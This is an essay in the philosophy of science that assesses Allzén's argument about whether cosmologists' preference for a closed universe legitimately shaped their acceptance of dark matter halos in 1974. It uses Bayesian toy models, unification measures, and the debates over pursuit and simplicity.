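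The evidence from galaxy clusters was no clearer. In 1958 the Soviet-Armenian astrophysicist Viktor Ambartsumian had proposed that the galaxies in them were flying apart. The difficulty was that clusters would then last only between 10 million and a billion years, so most should have dispersed long ago. The alternative was that astronomers had based their theories on less than 1% of the matter in existence, which the organisers of a 1961 conference on the subject found equally "distasteful". Other proposals included faint dwarf galaxies, black holes, massive neutrinos, a different law of gravity and observational errors.

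Some astronomers attacked the new papers. De Swart (2024), in *Five decades of missing matter*, recounts that Geoffrey Burbidge replied within months that there was "no unambiguous dynamical evidence" for very massive halos. Burbidge doubted that the motions of galaxies were a reliable guide to their masses.

Allzén relies most on Rubin's recollections. An eminent astronomer told her that she would find falling rotation speeds once she looked at fainter galaxies. When Agris Kalnajs argued in 1983 that at least a few galaxies needed no dark matter, many astronomers hoped he was right, although the data for his examples covered only a limited region. Rubin summed up the attitude as "dark matter was to be avoided, if at all possible". She was also careful about her own results, and in 1978 she and her colleagues called the level rotation curves "a necessary but not sufficient condition for massive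 halos".

Allzén argues that neither group was unreasonable. Many astronomers were asking whether the galaxy data forced them to accept a new kind of mass, so it was sensible to check the measurements and models first. Cosmologists were asking how much matter the universe contains, and unseen mass helped to answer that question.

Allzén can also use Rubin's wording to answer anyone who thinks that only the cosmologists let a preference affect their judgment. Astronomers who hoped to avoid dark matter also had a preference that did not come from the rotation curves. One might defend their caution by saying that scientists should not add new things to the world until they have to. That principle is respectable, but it is a background assumption that rests only partly on data. If every assessment of the halos involved some assumption of this kind, then the cosmologists cannot be at fault merely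 for having one.

The two groups were probably less sharply divided than this suggests. Saar recalled that most astronomers and physicists disliked the idea of invisible matter at first, but Yahil said that it went from heresy to orthodoxy within two years. In a 1979 review, the astronomers Sandra Faber and John Gallagher wrote that the discovery of invisible matter would likely endure, though Rubin remembered doubters as late as 1983. These accounts are compatible if most researchers accepted the idea in the later 1970s and a minority of astronomers remained doubtful, but nobody has counted how many were on each side.

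### Three conditions and how closure met them

A defence of the cosmologists has to exclude some preferences, or it would excuse any prejudice at all. Allzén proposes that a background constraint is defensible when it meets three conditions:

1. It "is independently motivated within an established modeling context".
2. It has "an established history of combining separate phenomena and models" into a coherent overall framework that has empirical support.
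3. It "is treated as defeasible rather than as dogma".

On Allzén's account, a preference must meet all three conditions to legitimately affect how theories are assessed. A preference that fails any of them may still guide a scientist's research.

The closure preference meets the condition of independent motivation most easily. Einstein argued for a closed universe in 1917 and Wheeler in 1953, long before anyone proposed halos to explain both rotation curves and clusters. Their reasons came from Mach's principle and general relativity, so they could not have invented the preference to help the halo hypothesis. Allzén also mentions theoretical arguments for a flat universe with Ω = 1. He groups these with the arguments for closure as support for a high density of matter, although they imply different shapes of space.

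Allzén writes that closure considerations had earlier "helped organize successful global inferences", but he gives no example of an inference that closure itself had organised. His best example of a successful non-empirical constraint is the cosmological principle, the assumption that the universe looks the same everywhere and in every direction on large scales. The British astrophysicist E. A. Milne formulated it in 1932, and cosmologists adopted it partly on philosophical grounds. Combined with general relativity, it produced the models that cosmologists still use, and substantial evidence now supports it. The condition that a constraint have a record of success is therefore easy to meet if the constraint is relativistic cosmology as a whole, but much harder if it is only the preference for a closed universe.

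On openness to revision, Allzén points out that Peebles and Partridge asked whether there was enough mass to close the universe, which allowed for the possibility that there was not. The Princeton paper also gave an empirical reason for a high density, based on how galaxies cluster. Cosmologists eventually gave up the expectation that matter alone would close the universe.

Allzén concludes that closure considerations were defensible "insofar as" they met the conditions, which is weaker than saying that they met them. A reader could accept his standard and still decide that the closure preference, or some cosmologists' version of it, did not meet it.

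Allzén had taken a different position in a draft posted in December 2025, *Bayesian Unification in the History of Dark Matter* (Allzén, 2025), which called the cosmologists' stance a "risky but epistemically permissible heuristic rather than sheer bias". The three conditions do not appear in that draft. The January 2026 version introduces them to separate defensible constraints from those that are "merely heuristic", and so uses his earlier term for the cosmologists' stance to describe constraints that fall short of being defensible.

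He also changed his assessment of the outcome. The December draft called the preference "ultimately correct" because the universe does contain a great deal of dark matter. This was a weak argument, since the cosmologists had wanted enough matter to close the universe, and there is not nearly that much. The January version drops the argument and says that the original expectation failed, while the broader idea that the universe contains a large amount of unseen mass survived. This is an improvement, because whether a preference was reasonable in 1974 should not depend on what astronomers found decades later.

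### What a higher prior does

The December draft attributes the disagreement to the priors and illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose an astronomer gives halos a probability of 0.15 before considering the evidence, and a cosmologist who expects a high density gives them 0.40. They agree on the Bayes factor. If it is 2, the astronomer's odds rise from about 0.18 (0.15/0.85) to 0.35, a probability of 0.26.

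| Bayes factor | Astronomer (prior 0.15) | Cosmologist (prior 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.73 |

With a Bayes factor of 2, the cosmologist already thinks halos probably exist, while the astronomer thinks they probably do not. With a Bayes factor of 4, the astronomer has only just reached the cosmologist's starting point. The gap between them is also slightly wider than before they looked at the evidence.

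This reproduces the historical disagreement without either person making a mistake in reasoning, but it does little to justify the cosmologist, since stubbornness could produce the same prior. In the January version, Allzén drops the numbers and puts more weight on the link between galaxies and clusters.

### How one fact can inform another

Allzén takes his account of that link from the philosopher Wayne Myrvold, who proposed in 2003 that a hypothesis unifies two facts when it makes each informative about the other. A hypothesis does this if a scientist can learn little about one fact from the other until she assumes the hypothesis. Allzén calls this mutual-information unification. It differs from giving two facts a common cause, because a cause can be described so vaguely that one of its effects provides no information about the other.

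A toy model illustrates this. Suppose that halos, if they exist, are either heavy in every galaxy or light in every galaxy, with equal probability. Let p₁ be the finding that clusters are missing a lot of mass, and p₂ the finding that orbital speeds stay level. Each has a probability of 0.9 if halos are heavy and 0.1 if they are light.

Before anyone looks, each finding has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the two had nothing to do with each other, the probability of both would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But both depend on the same halos, so the probability of both is

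0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41

An astronomer who learns that clusters are missing mass becomes 90% sure that halos are heavy, and so raises the probability of level orbital speeds from 0.5 to 0.82, which is 1.64 times as high. Once she knows for certain that halos are heavy, the missing mass in clusters gives her no further evidence about orbital speeds. In Allzén's terms, the halo parameter "screens off" one finding from the other.

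The link can also count against halos. The combination of missing mass in clusters and falling orbital speeds has a probability of only 0.09 if the halos are shared, compared with 0.25 if the findings are unconnected. Scientists who accept the link therefore risk finding evidence against the halo hypothesis. This supports Allzén's view, because someone who only wanted to protect the hypothesis would prefer a version that no combination of findings could count against.

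The gain also grows quickly as more findings depend on the same parameter. With five such findings, the joint probability is about 0.295, which is 9.4 times the 0.031 expected if they are unconnected. This may be why the Princeton plot impressed people who distrusted the individual measurements. Alar Toomre, who had dismissed Ostriker and Peebles's earlier argument for halos as "kind of baloney", recalled that each piece of evidence was somewhat shaky but that five pieces pointed the same way. The factor of 9.4 is too high for the real case, though, because the five methods shared some assumptions, such as the distances to the galaxies, and an error in one assumption could affect several methods at once.

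This works only if the parameter affects how probable the findings are. If each finding has a probability of 0.5 whether halos are heavy or light, the joint probability is 0.25 and the gain disappears, even though halos are still the common cause.

### Which measure of support makes the sum exact

Myrvold's measure turns the factor of 1.64 into a quantity that a scientist can add to the support from each finding alone. For two facts and any set of assumptions X, their mutual information is

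I(p₁; p₂ | X) = log [ Pr(p₁, p₂ | X) / (Pr(p₁ | X) × Pr(p₂ | X)) ]

It is zero if the facts are independent, and log 1.64 in the toy model. The unification that a hypothesis h achieves is the mutual information of the facts given h and the background b, minus their mutual information given b alone:

U = I(p₁; p₂ | h, b) − I(p₁; p₂ | b)

Suppose we measure the support that evidence e gives to h by log [Pr(e | h, b) / Pr(e | b)], which compares the probability of e given h and b with its probability given b alone. Then the support from p₁ and p₂ together equals the support from p₁, plus the support from p₂, plus U. This follows from writing out the fractions and cancelling.

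Allzén uses a different measure, the logarithm of the Bayes factor, log [Pr(e | h, b) / Pr(e | ¬h, b)]. He then adds the same U, but the sum is no longer exact in general. For a Bayes factor, the correct extra term is the mutual information given h minus the mutual information given ¬h. These differ because the background b leaves open whether there are halos.

The difference can be large. Suppose that each finding has a probability of 0.25 without halos, and that the two are independent in that case. Each finding alone has a Bayes factor of 0.5/0.25 = 2. Both together have a Bayes factor of 0.41/0.0625 = 6.56, which is 2 × 2 × 1.64. For the cosmologist who gives halos a probability of 0.40, each finding has an overall probability of 0.35, and both together have a probability of about 0.20. That is again about 1.64 times what it would be if they were independent. She already treats the findings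 as related, because learning either one makes her more confident of halos and therefore of the other. U is then almost exactly zero, and Allzén's sum gives a joint Bayes factor of about 4 instead of the correct 6.56.

This result is awkward for an account of cosmologists who already took unseen mass seriously, but it is easy to repair. Allzén says that the decomposition holds "under appropriate assumptions", and it does hold for someone who initially gives halos almost no chance, since b and ¬h then amount to nearly the same thing. Subtracting the mutual information given ¬h makes it hold for everyone. Allzén later compares the halo framework directly with one in which the two findings are unconnected, and that comparison does not require U. The mistake affects how he divides up the support, but it does not affect his main claim that a link which exists only if there are halos can make two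 findings stronger evidence together than they would be separately.

### How known facts can give new support

The Princeton and Tartu groups built their hypothesis to fit known observations. *Mass determinations and dark matter at intermediate scales* describes the Princeton paper as a summary that "contained no new work". This raises the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour posed in the early 1980s. A scientist who is already certain of a fact gives it a probability of 1, so learning it again cannot change her confidence in anything. Suppose a cosmologist is certain of the observations, gives halos a probability of 0.40, and believes that halos guarantee the observations. Bayes' theorem gives 1 × 0.40/1 = 0.40, which is the probability she started with.

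One response is to ask how confident a scientist would be in the hypothesis if she did not know the observations, and then let her learn them. Allzén rejects this as a description of 1974, because nobody forgot the rotation curves and relearned them. He also cannot say that the facts were new in either sense philosophers usually consider. They lacked temporal novelty because astronomers knew them before the hypothesis existed, and use novelty because the two groups used them to construct it.

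He concludes that on these accounts the facts should not support halos at all, which goes a little too far. Under the rule about use novelty that he quotes from the philosopher John Earman, a fact only supports a theory less if scientists used it to build that theory than if they did not, so it can still give some support.

Allzén's own answer is that people learned in 1974 that the two findings constrain each other if there are halos. He calls this structural novelty, and he calls the change in what the old facts can be evidence for "evidential reconfiguration". To measure the gain, he compares two frameworks. In the first, the two facts belong to separate problems, so their joint probability is the product of their individual probabilities. In the second, both depend on a shared halo parameter, and one averages over its values. If the pair of facts is more probable under the second framework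 than under the first, it supports the second.

The averaging protects against a hypothesis that fits the data only because someone adjusted it afterwards. In the toy model, a supporter of halos could look at the two findings, decide that halos are heavy and claim a joint probability of 0.81, which would suggest a gain of 3.24 over unconnected findings. Averaging over heavy and light halos gives a gain of only 1.64, because the original hypothesis allowed either kind.

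It is less clear that Allzén has avoided imagined ignorance altogether. Assigning the two findings a probability of 0.41 in one framework and 0.25 in the other requires setting aside the fact that everyone already knew them. He could reply that these probabilities belong to the models and not to anyone's state of mind, just as a fair coin has a one in four chance of landing heads twice even after it has done so. That seems reasonable, but other Bayesians could say the same without mentioning structural novelty. Allzén does not claim to have solved the problem of old evidence in general, but his account adds an explanation of why the facts could gain force in 1974, when people had known them for years.

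The closure preference helped cosmologists notice the link and take it seriously, but it is not part of the calculation of the gain. A critic might take this as a reason to leave the preference out of the assessment.

### Three ways the gain could fail

Allzén accepts that a shared parameter does not guarantee a gain, and names three ways it might fail to produce one. One is that a fact leaves the parameter so uncertain that it gives no useful expectation about the other fact. This was a real risk for the rotation curves, which the Princeton group had out to 30 kiloparsecs. A halo that stops there and one that continues to 500 kiloparsecs produce the same curve over that range, but the larger one has about 17 times the mass, because level speeds mean that mass grows in proportion to distance. Rotation curves alone therefore gave very little information about how much mass galaxies contribute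 to a cluster.

The halo hypothesis itself may also be too loose, since many kinds of halo could account for the mass missing from a cluster without determining the orbital speeds within its galaxies. For example, the missing mass could lie in halos around the galaxies or be spread out between them. If it is mostly between them, the galaxies could have light halos and orbital speeds that fall with distance from the center.

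Measurements at intermediate distances did much to reduce both problems. Astronomers used paired galaxies and satellites to estimate the mass beyond the last detectable gas but well within the scale of a cluster, and the estimates were roughly consistent. Allzén simplifies the 1974 papers to two facts and one parameter. This makes his argument easier to follow, but it leaves out the evidence that did most to connect the two facts, so the actual case was stronger than his reconstruction.

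The gain could also vanish if a rival hypothesis links the facts equally well without halos. In the toy model, suppose a different law of gravity makes both findings depend on one new constant and raises their joint probability without halos from 0.0625 to 0.1025. The Bayes factor for halos then drops from 6.56 back to 4. Allzén adds that the rival must be comparably well motivated, since anyone can invent a connection after the fact.

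Such a rival already existed in 1974. De Swart and colleagues mention that a few researchers had considered galaxies and clusters together before then, citing, among others, A. Finzi's 1963 paper on whether Newton's law holds at long distances. Allzén allows for this by claiming only that no widely accepted link existed before the halo papers. But given Finzi's paper, a scientist in 1974 could have welcomed the connection between the two problems and still asked whether it favoured unseen mass or a new law of gravity.

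## The view that it only tells scientists what to work on

A critic can accept nearly all of Allzén's account of 1974 but argue that the wish for a closed universe gave cosmologists no reason to become more confident that the missing mass was there. On this view, the wish gave them a good reason to look for the mass, and to study galaxies and clusters together, but any extra confidence should have come from evidence about the galaxies.

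### Discovery, pursuit and acceptance

In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach separated the context of discovery, in which someone thinks of a hypothesis, from the context of justification, in which scientists ask whether the evidence supports it. He thought philosophers could only analyse justification, because no set of rules could produce a "discovery machine" to replace a genius. Karl Popper agreed on this. If they were right, the case for halos is equally strong whether a cosmologist got the idea from Mach or from a dream.

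Larry Laudan argued in 1977 that scientists also have to decide which ideas deserve their time, and that they can do this well or badly. He called this the context of pursuit. Frank Cabrera, in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit*, lists several ways in which pursuing a theory differs from believing it. A scientist can choose to pursue a theory, much as she can choose to apply for a grant, but she cannot simply choose to believe one. She can sensibly pursue ten hypotheses when at most one of them can be true. She can also work on an idea that is still too vague to be true or false. Pursuit does involve some commitment, since she has to take the idea for granted in parts of her work, but she need not think it probable. (Confusingly, Cabrera calls this commitment "acceptance", which was Laudan's word for treating a theory as worthy of belief.)

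Cabrera uses the distinction to explain the quarrel over string theory, which physicists cannot test directly at any energy they can reach. When its supporters express "trust" in the theory, they might mean that it is probably true or that it deserves a lot of work. He thinks both sides regularly confuse these two claims.

Statements about the closed universe vary in the same way. Peebles and Partridge only wanted to learn whether there was enough mass to close the universe. Einstein went further. In a 1922 passage that de Swart quotes, he wrote that "from the standpoint of epistemology" it was more satisfying for matter to determine the mechanical properties of space completely, as he thought it did in a closed universe. Ostriker remembered the expectation of a high density as a kind of belief. The pursuit view is therefore better understood as a claim about what people were entitled to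 think than as a description of what everyone thought at the time.

Dicke's argument from coincidence is an example of a preference that helped research even if it justified no belief. Antoniou and Fay read it as a heuristic for a period with little data. It inspired Alan Guth's work on inflation, though it did not show that space was probably flat.

### What strict Bayesians rule out

Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, who wrote a well-known defence of Bayesian reasoning, seem at first to support the pursuit view. Allzén cites them among the philosophers who think that unification adds nothing to the support for a hypothesis beyond its prior and its likelihoods. Suppose two hypotheses each give the galaxy findings a probability of 0.41, but one explains them with a single kind of halo and the other with two unrelated causes. The Bayes factor between them is 1, so the findings do not favour the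 neater hypothesis, though its neatness may still be a reason to work on it.

A preference for a closed universe likewise has no separate place in Bayes' theorem, but it can still affect the prior. Howson and Urbach say little to prevent this. They describe probabilities as "subjective assessments of credibility" (quoted in Critical Rationalism's *The Duhem Problem*, 2018) and require a scientist's degrees of belief to obey the probability calculus. A cosmologist who is 90% sure the universe is closed because she finds Mach convincing can meet that requirement.

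Anyone who thinks a preference for closure should never affect belief therefore needs a stricter rule than Howson and Urbach provide. Howson and Urbach don't provide a theory of what to work on either, because, as Cabrera points out, standard Bayesianism is about what to believe and doesn't directly address that question.

### Deleting the preference

The pursuit view has a better argument, which uses Allzén's own calculation against him:

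1. Once someone has stated the halo hypothesis, the orbital speeds and the missing mass in clusters are informative about each other, because both depend on the unseen mass per galaxy.
2. Now delete the closure preference from the background b. A galaxy with a given halo has the same orbital speeds in a closed universe as in an open one, and contributes the same mass to its cluster.
3. The probabilities of the findings therefore stay the same, and so does the gain from linking them.
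4. The preference helped people to find the link, but it did not support it.

Allzén more or less makes the deletion himself. When he works out the gain, he lists general relativity, ordinary matter and measurement conventions as background assumptions, but not closure.

Some assumptions are harder to delete. Without a law of gravity, for example, nobody could calculate a mass from an orbital speed, and the link between spirals and clusters would disappear. The test therefore separates assumptions that an inference needs from those that only led someone to make the inference.

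Step 3 is not quite safe, however. Calculating the gain requires a probability for each possible halo mass, and a preference for closure could change those probabilities. In the toy model, where each finding has a probability of 0.9 with heavy halos and 0.1 with light ones, a cosmologist who expects a dense universe might give heavy halos a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.5. The joint probability of the two findings is then

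0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.65

This is 2.6 times the joint probability of unconnected findings, instead of 1.64 times. The link matters less than before, because she already expected each finding with a probability of 0.74, and 0.65 is only about 1.19 times 0.74². But her preference has changed how strongly the data support halos, so deleting the preference would now make a difference.

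The Princeton group worked from the masses of galaxies to the density of the universe, not the other way around. If they had started from closure and put all the missing matter in galaxies, they would have expected a mass-to-light ratio of about 1,000, five times the ratio they found. The deletion argument therefore works for the case they published, but it does not follow that a preference can never affect a Bayes factor.

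### The Estonian paper as a comparison

If the closure preference only helped people find the link, someone without it should have been able to make the same case another way. The Tartu group came close. Allzén points out that Einasto, Kaasik and Saar started from the mass missing in clusters and proposed massive coronas to "considerably reduce (if not remove)" it. They still reached much the same proposal as the Princeton group.

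Antoniou (2025), in *Why Did the Dark Matter Hypothesis Supersede Modified Gravity in the 1980s?*, reads the Tartu group's paper differently. He cites both 1974 papers as evidence that the need to reach the critical density helped motivate the dark matter hypothesis, and notes that the Tartu group compared their result with that density. But the comparison is weak evidence that they wanted to reach it, since, as Saar recalled, every cosmological paper needed an estimate of the density, and the critical density is the obvious value to compare it with. Antoniou's reading fits the Princeton paper, which opens with the just-closed universe, much better than it fits the Tartu paper.

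The comparison is still limited, because it involves only two papers and concerns how people arrived at the halo hypothesis. Allzén also wants to explain why cosmologists were more willing than astronomers to accept it. Testing that explanation would require knowing how cosmologists without the preference responded to the evidence for halos.

Gott and his colleagues are the nearest thing to such a group, since they accepted large amounts of unseen mass around galaxies while arguing for an open universe. But they had a theoretical preference of their own. Antoniou and Fay quote their complaint that a closed model would need several "apparently ad hoc" processes to fit observations that an open model explained simply. Antoniou and Fay also find that by the early 1980s most cosmologists believed in a new kind of unseen matter, not made of ordinary atoms, whatever they thought about the shape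 of space. Cosmologists could therefore be convinced of dark matter without agreeing on closure. This does not show how much closure mattered in 1974, however, because by the early 1980s they had more evidence, including the abundances of light elements and the smoothness of the microwave background.

### What makes an idea worth pursuing

Someone who says the preference only guides which theories to pursue still has to explain when it is a good reason to pursue one, since otherwise any whim would count as a good reason. Duerr and Wolf develop a standard in *Cosmic conundrums, common origins, and omnivorous constraints*, drawing on the work of the historian Michel Janssen. He studied inferences that trace several puzzling coincidences to a common origin, such as an asteroid impact or the movement of tectonic plates. They have roughly this form: if X were true, it would explain a, b and c,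 so X is true.

Duerr and Wolf weaken the conclusion to the claim that X deserves further work. They do so because people can trust an explanation only if they know what explanations in that field are usually like. A detective can infer a culprit from a few clues because she knows how crimes are usually committed, but scientists with a new hypothesis often lack that kind of experience. Duerr and Wolf also broaden the premises by letting X account for any "constraint", meaning any fact in our background knowledge, theoretical or observational. X need not be a cause, and it may fit the constraints together without strictly explaining them.

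They offer two ways to decide whether an idea that accounts for many constraints is worth pursuing:

- **Coherence.** The idea should plausibly promise to earn evidential support later. It should be consistent, explain a good deal, fit with other knowledge and come with methods for solving its remaining problems.
- **Costs and benefits.** The expected gains in explanation and understanding should outweigh the research effort. Simplicity, easy tests and familiar methods all reduce that effort. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, develop this approach in more general terms.

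These standards exclude some ideas. Duerr and Wolf think modified Newtonian dynamics (MOND), Mordehai Milgrom's 1983 alternative to dark matter, fails the test of coherence because it conflicts with too much of the rest of physics.

They count three constraints for dark matter in 1974: the cluster discrepancy, the flat rotation curves, and the gap between the observed density of the universe and the density needed to close it. They regard the gap as the "missing link" that made dark matter worth taking seriously. On the cost-benefit standard, the benefit of explaining all three together plausibly outweighed the extra parameters. Dark matter also required no change to general relativity, so researchers could keep using their existing methods.

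The gap may not belong on this list. Astronomers had measured the other two discrepancies, but the density they measured, though well below the critical value, is a problem only for someone who expects the universe to reach that value. By Duerr and Wolf's definition a constraint is a fact, and nobody knew that the universe was closed. Duerr and Wolf also describe the three as pointing "more or less consistently" to the same amount of missing mass, although the halos of 1974 supplied only a fifth of what closure required. The other two constraints alone would arguably have made halos worth pursuing.

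We can repeat the deletion test for pursuit using Antoniou's list of what attracted researchers to dark matter by the early 1980s. He thinks they mainly considered how many problems a hypothesis might solve, how well it fitted established theories, and whether they could test it independently. He presents these as the criteria scientists seem to have used, not necessarily the best ones. The wish for a closed universe appears among the problems dark matter might solve. Without it, dark matter could still help with clusters, rotation curves, the stability of spiral galaxies and the growth of cosmic structure. Milgrom at first offered a solution only to the first two, and took six more years to suggest one for the third. By the 1980s, then, closure probably made little difference even to what was worth pursuing.

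The cost-benefit standard does not always identify a single best approach. Wolf and Duerr (2024), in *Promising Stabs in the Dark*, apply it to dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. They compare four approaches: a cosmological constant, a modified law of gravity, a new field that changes over time (quintessence), and models in which matter is spread too unevenly for the usual equations to hold. None is clearly the most promising. They recommend working on several at once while trying as hard as possible to find where the standard model, which uses the cosmological constant, fails.

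Wolf and Duerr are also suspicious of some preferences that physicists bring to the choice. Many physicists think the measured value of the cosmological constant is too close to zero to be a coincidence. Wolf and Duerr ask whether this expectation has any physical basis or is only a subjective hunch or an aesthetic preference. If it is only a hunch, it is a poor reason even for choosing what to work on. Merely liking the idea of closed space would be an equally poor reason. Einstein would have a better one, because a closed space removed the need for boundary conditions at infinity, a simplification that could make a theory easier to work with.

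### Value and probability

It is also hard to use the cost-benefit standard to keep a preference away from belief, because expected benefits depend on probabilities. Suppose a search for halos would take 5 units of effort, success would be worth 100 on the same scale, and a cosmologist gives it a 10% chance. The expected benefit is 10, which is more than the effort, so she should search even though she thinks she will probably fail. Scientists usually have this kind of reason when they pursue a hypothesis they don't believe.

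Suppose a preference for closure raises the expected benefit to 20. Success might now be worth 200, because finding halos would also help to determine the shape of the universe, or she might now think halos have a 20% chance of existing. The decision is the same either way, but in the second case she has changed her mind about the world. Someone who says that closure should affect only pursuit must mean that it may change how much an answer is worth but not how likely it is. Peebles and Partridge's curiosity about the density fits this view well. The cosmologists Allzén describes do not, because he thinks closure plausibly raised their prior for extra mass.

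### Three replies

Allzén anticipates the pursuit view in a footnote, where he calls a constraint "non-normative" if it expresses only a preference for a research direction and does not meet his three conditions. This makes clear that he claims more for closure than a role in pursuit, but it is a definition and gives the critic no reason to agree. The label is also unfortunate, because Cabrera, like Duerr and Wolf, treats what scientists ought to work on as a normative question, with better and worse answers. And Allzén often describes closure in terms that a pursuit theorist could accept, as when he writes that it shaped "which avenues of integration were worth pursuing". His three conditions could serve as a standard for good research directions with very few changes.

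A more substantial reply is that deciding which hypotheses to compare is part of assessing them. Before 1974 hardly anyone had compared shared halos with unconnected causes, so few could say that the data favoured halos. The choice of hypotheses also affects the result. Suppose a scientist gives unconnected causes a prior of 0.6, and halos and a modified law of gravity 0.2 each. The two findings have a joint probability of 0.25 on the first hypothesis and 0.41 on each of the others. After taking the findings into account, her confidence in halos is 0.26. If she leaves out modified gravity and scales up the other two priors so that they sum to 1, it is 0.35.

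So a preference that limits the hypotheses under consideration can change what a scientist believes. But this example gives little reason to adopt such a preference, since her extra confidence in halos comes from ignoring a rival. A pursuit theorist can reply that she should put the rival back. He can also say that the preference for closure was no longer needed once the halo hypothesis was under consideration, because any astronomer could then make the comparison without caring whether space was closed. This seems right. The example shows that pursuit can affect belief, but not that a preference for closure is a reason to believe anything.

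The reply about priors is harder to answer. The deletion argument is about the Bayes factor and doesn't settle how confident a scientist should be before seeing the evidence. A cosmologist and an astronomer with different priors can agree about the strength of the evidence and still end up with very different confidence in a theory. Deleting closure from the calculation of the gain does not change that difference.

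The pursuit theorist could insist that a prior should respond only to data, and that without data scientists should treat the possibilities as equally likely. But the result depends on how they divide the possibilities. If closed, flat and open space are equally likely, the universe has a two-thirds chance of reaching the critical density. If instead every value of Ω between 0 and 2 is equally likely, the chance is a half. If halos again have a 50% chance in a universe that reaches that density and a 10% chance otherwise, their prior is about 0.37 in the first case and 0.30 in the second. Michael Huemer, in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, takes this familiar problem as a reason to let explanatory considerations help set the priors.

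A cosmologist in 1974 therefore needed some opinion about how likely a dense universe was. If a dense universe made halos more likely, consistency required her to let that opinion affect her confidence in halos. She would still have needed an opinion about density if she had kept closure out of her beliefs. Antoniou also notes, following the philosopher Allan Franklin, that the same reasons can sometimes justify both pursuing a hypothesis and accepting it. The pursuit view is right that closure added nothing to the published link between spirals and clusters. Whether closure could justify a higher prior depends on whether Mach's principle, or the distrust of coincidences, gave a good reason to expect enough matter to close the universe.

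## The view that a preference is only as good as the facts behind it

A liking for closed space may be a poor basis for an opinion about the density of the universe, even if that opinion could properly affect a cosmologist's confidence in halos. Two philosophers of science have defended a strict test for such preferences. They mostly discuss simplicity, which scientists invoke far more often than closure, and argue that simplicity favours a hypothesis only when particular facts about the subject make the simpler hypothesis more likely to be true.

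### Simplicity and the musk oxen

Scientists often choose the simplest hypothesis that fits their data, a rule known as parsimony or Ockham's razor. Elliott Sober, in *Let's razor Ockham's razor*, asks how simplicity could make a hypothesis more plausible. By Bayes' theorem, evidence E leaves H₁ more probable than H₂ exactly when

Pr(E | H₁) × Pr(H₁) > Pr(E | H₂) × Pr(H₂)

Bayes' theorem has no separate term for simplicity, so simplicity can affect the assessment of a theory only by raising its likelihood or its prior probability. Whether it does so depends on what the world is like.

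One of Sober's examples is the musk ox. When wolves attack, the adult males form a circle facing outwards, with the females and young inside. The males protect animals they are not related to, which seems bad for them but good for the herd. One explanation is group selection, in which herds that formed circles died out less often and founded more new herds. In 1966 the biologist George Williams proposed instead that each animal does what is best for itself. A large animal does best to stand its ground against a wolf and a small one does best to run, so the males stay on the outside while the others flee to the middle. Williams preferred this explanation because it was more parsimonious.

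Both hypotheses predict the circle, so the preference must come from their prior probabilities. Sober reconstructs the reason as follows. Selfish animals leave more offspring than self-sacrificing ones within any one herd, so self-sacrifice can spread only if herds differ enough in how common it is and start new herds before the selfish animals take over. If few species live in groups like that, a trait picked at random probably did not evolve by group selection. Williams's appeal to simplicity was really an estimate of how common such groups are. Biologists can check that estimate, and it stops mattering once they find a species whose groups have the right structure.

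The example applies only imperfectly to cosmology, because biologists can count species but nobody can count universes. Sober doubts that a theory such as Newton's has a prior probability at all, since it is not the outcome of a chance process. He still expects scientists to support a judgment of plausibility with concrete assumptions, even when they cannot quantify it. The review of his later book *Ockham's Razors* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that these assumptions need not include the claim that the world is simple. Likewise, someone who favours a closed universe need not think that nature tends towards closed spaces, but does need some claim about the universe that makes a closed one more likely.

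### Curie's few crystals

John Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* extends this idea to all inductive inference, meaning any inference whose conclusion goes beyond its premises. Norton argues that facts about the subject, rather than any universal rule, separate good inductions from bad ones.

His main example is Marie Curie's work on radium. She had to treat several tons of uranium ore residue and carry out thousands of crystallisations to obtain a few tenths of a gram. In 1903 she reported that crystals of radium chloride looked exactly like those of barium chloride, and ten years later Ernest Rutherford stated this as a general fact about radium salts. Hardly anyone had seen a crystal of radium chloride, yet neither Curie nor Rutherford seemed to doubt the generalisation.

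The pattern "some As are B, so all As are B" cannot explain their confidence. Curie could have used it to infer that all radium chloride is in Paris, because her samples were there. The pattern also fails for some properties of crystals. A chemist who finds a perfectly cubic crystal of table salt will not infer that all salt crystals are perfect cubes, because salt crystals come in many shapes that belong to the same geometrical family.

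Curie could rely on a century of crystallography. René Just Haüy had proposed that every crystalline substance has one characteristic form. If that were strictly true, one good crystal would be enough to deduce the form of all other crystals of the same substance. Chemists later found exceptions, such as carbon, which forms both graphite and diamond, so the principle held only generally. The main risk was that radium chloride would be another exception. Curie reduced this risk by describing its crystals as the same as barium chloride's. Radium and barium are so alike chemically that if one chloride had several forms, the other probably would too.

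Norton concludes that "all induction is local", and that scientists find out how risky an inference is by investigating the facts behind it. He treats simplicity the same way, quoting Sober's remark that an appeal to it is "a surrogate for stating an empirical background theory". He makes an exception when scientists use simplicity to choose what to try first. Edwin Hubble was sensible to try a straight line for the relation between the distances of galaxies and their speeds, because he could quickly find out from new data if it was wrong, but this gave him a reason only to pursue the hypothesis, not to believe it.

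If Sober and Norton are right, a defensible non-empirical preference is an unstated factual claim. Someone who prefers a closed universe should be able to state the claim, and others can then ask whether it is true.

This view may go too far. *The Facts of the Matter* (2022) objects that the central disputes about induction concern its proper standards and aims, which are not matters of fact. An astronomer and a cosmologist could agree that halos have a 50% chance of existing and still disagree about whether to accept them, because the astronomer wants stronger evidence before admitting a new kind of mass. This is a fair defence of the astronomers' caution, but it helps the preference for a closed universe much less, because that preference is about what the universe is like, not how much evidence to demand.

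### Independent of what?

Allzén first asks for independent motivation, but does not specify whether this motivation must be independent of the disputed data, the hypothesis it favours, or the framework in which scientists state both.

Independence from the data in dispute prevents double counting. The astronomer in the earlier example gave halos a probability of 0.20, and evidence with a Bayes factor of 4 raised this to 0.50. If the same rotation curves and clusters had already persuaded her that the universe is dense, and she had raised her prior for halos accordingly, she would be using the evidence twice. In the worst case she would multiply her odds by 4 a second time and end at 0.80. The preference for closure avoids this problem because Einstein and Wheeler did not base it on those data.

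But the condition should not require independence from all data. For Norton, a motivation unconnected to any fact gives no support, so the strictest reading of the condition would admit exactly the preferences it ought to exclude.

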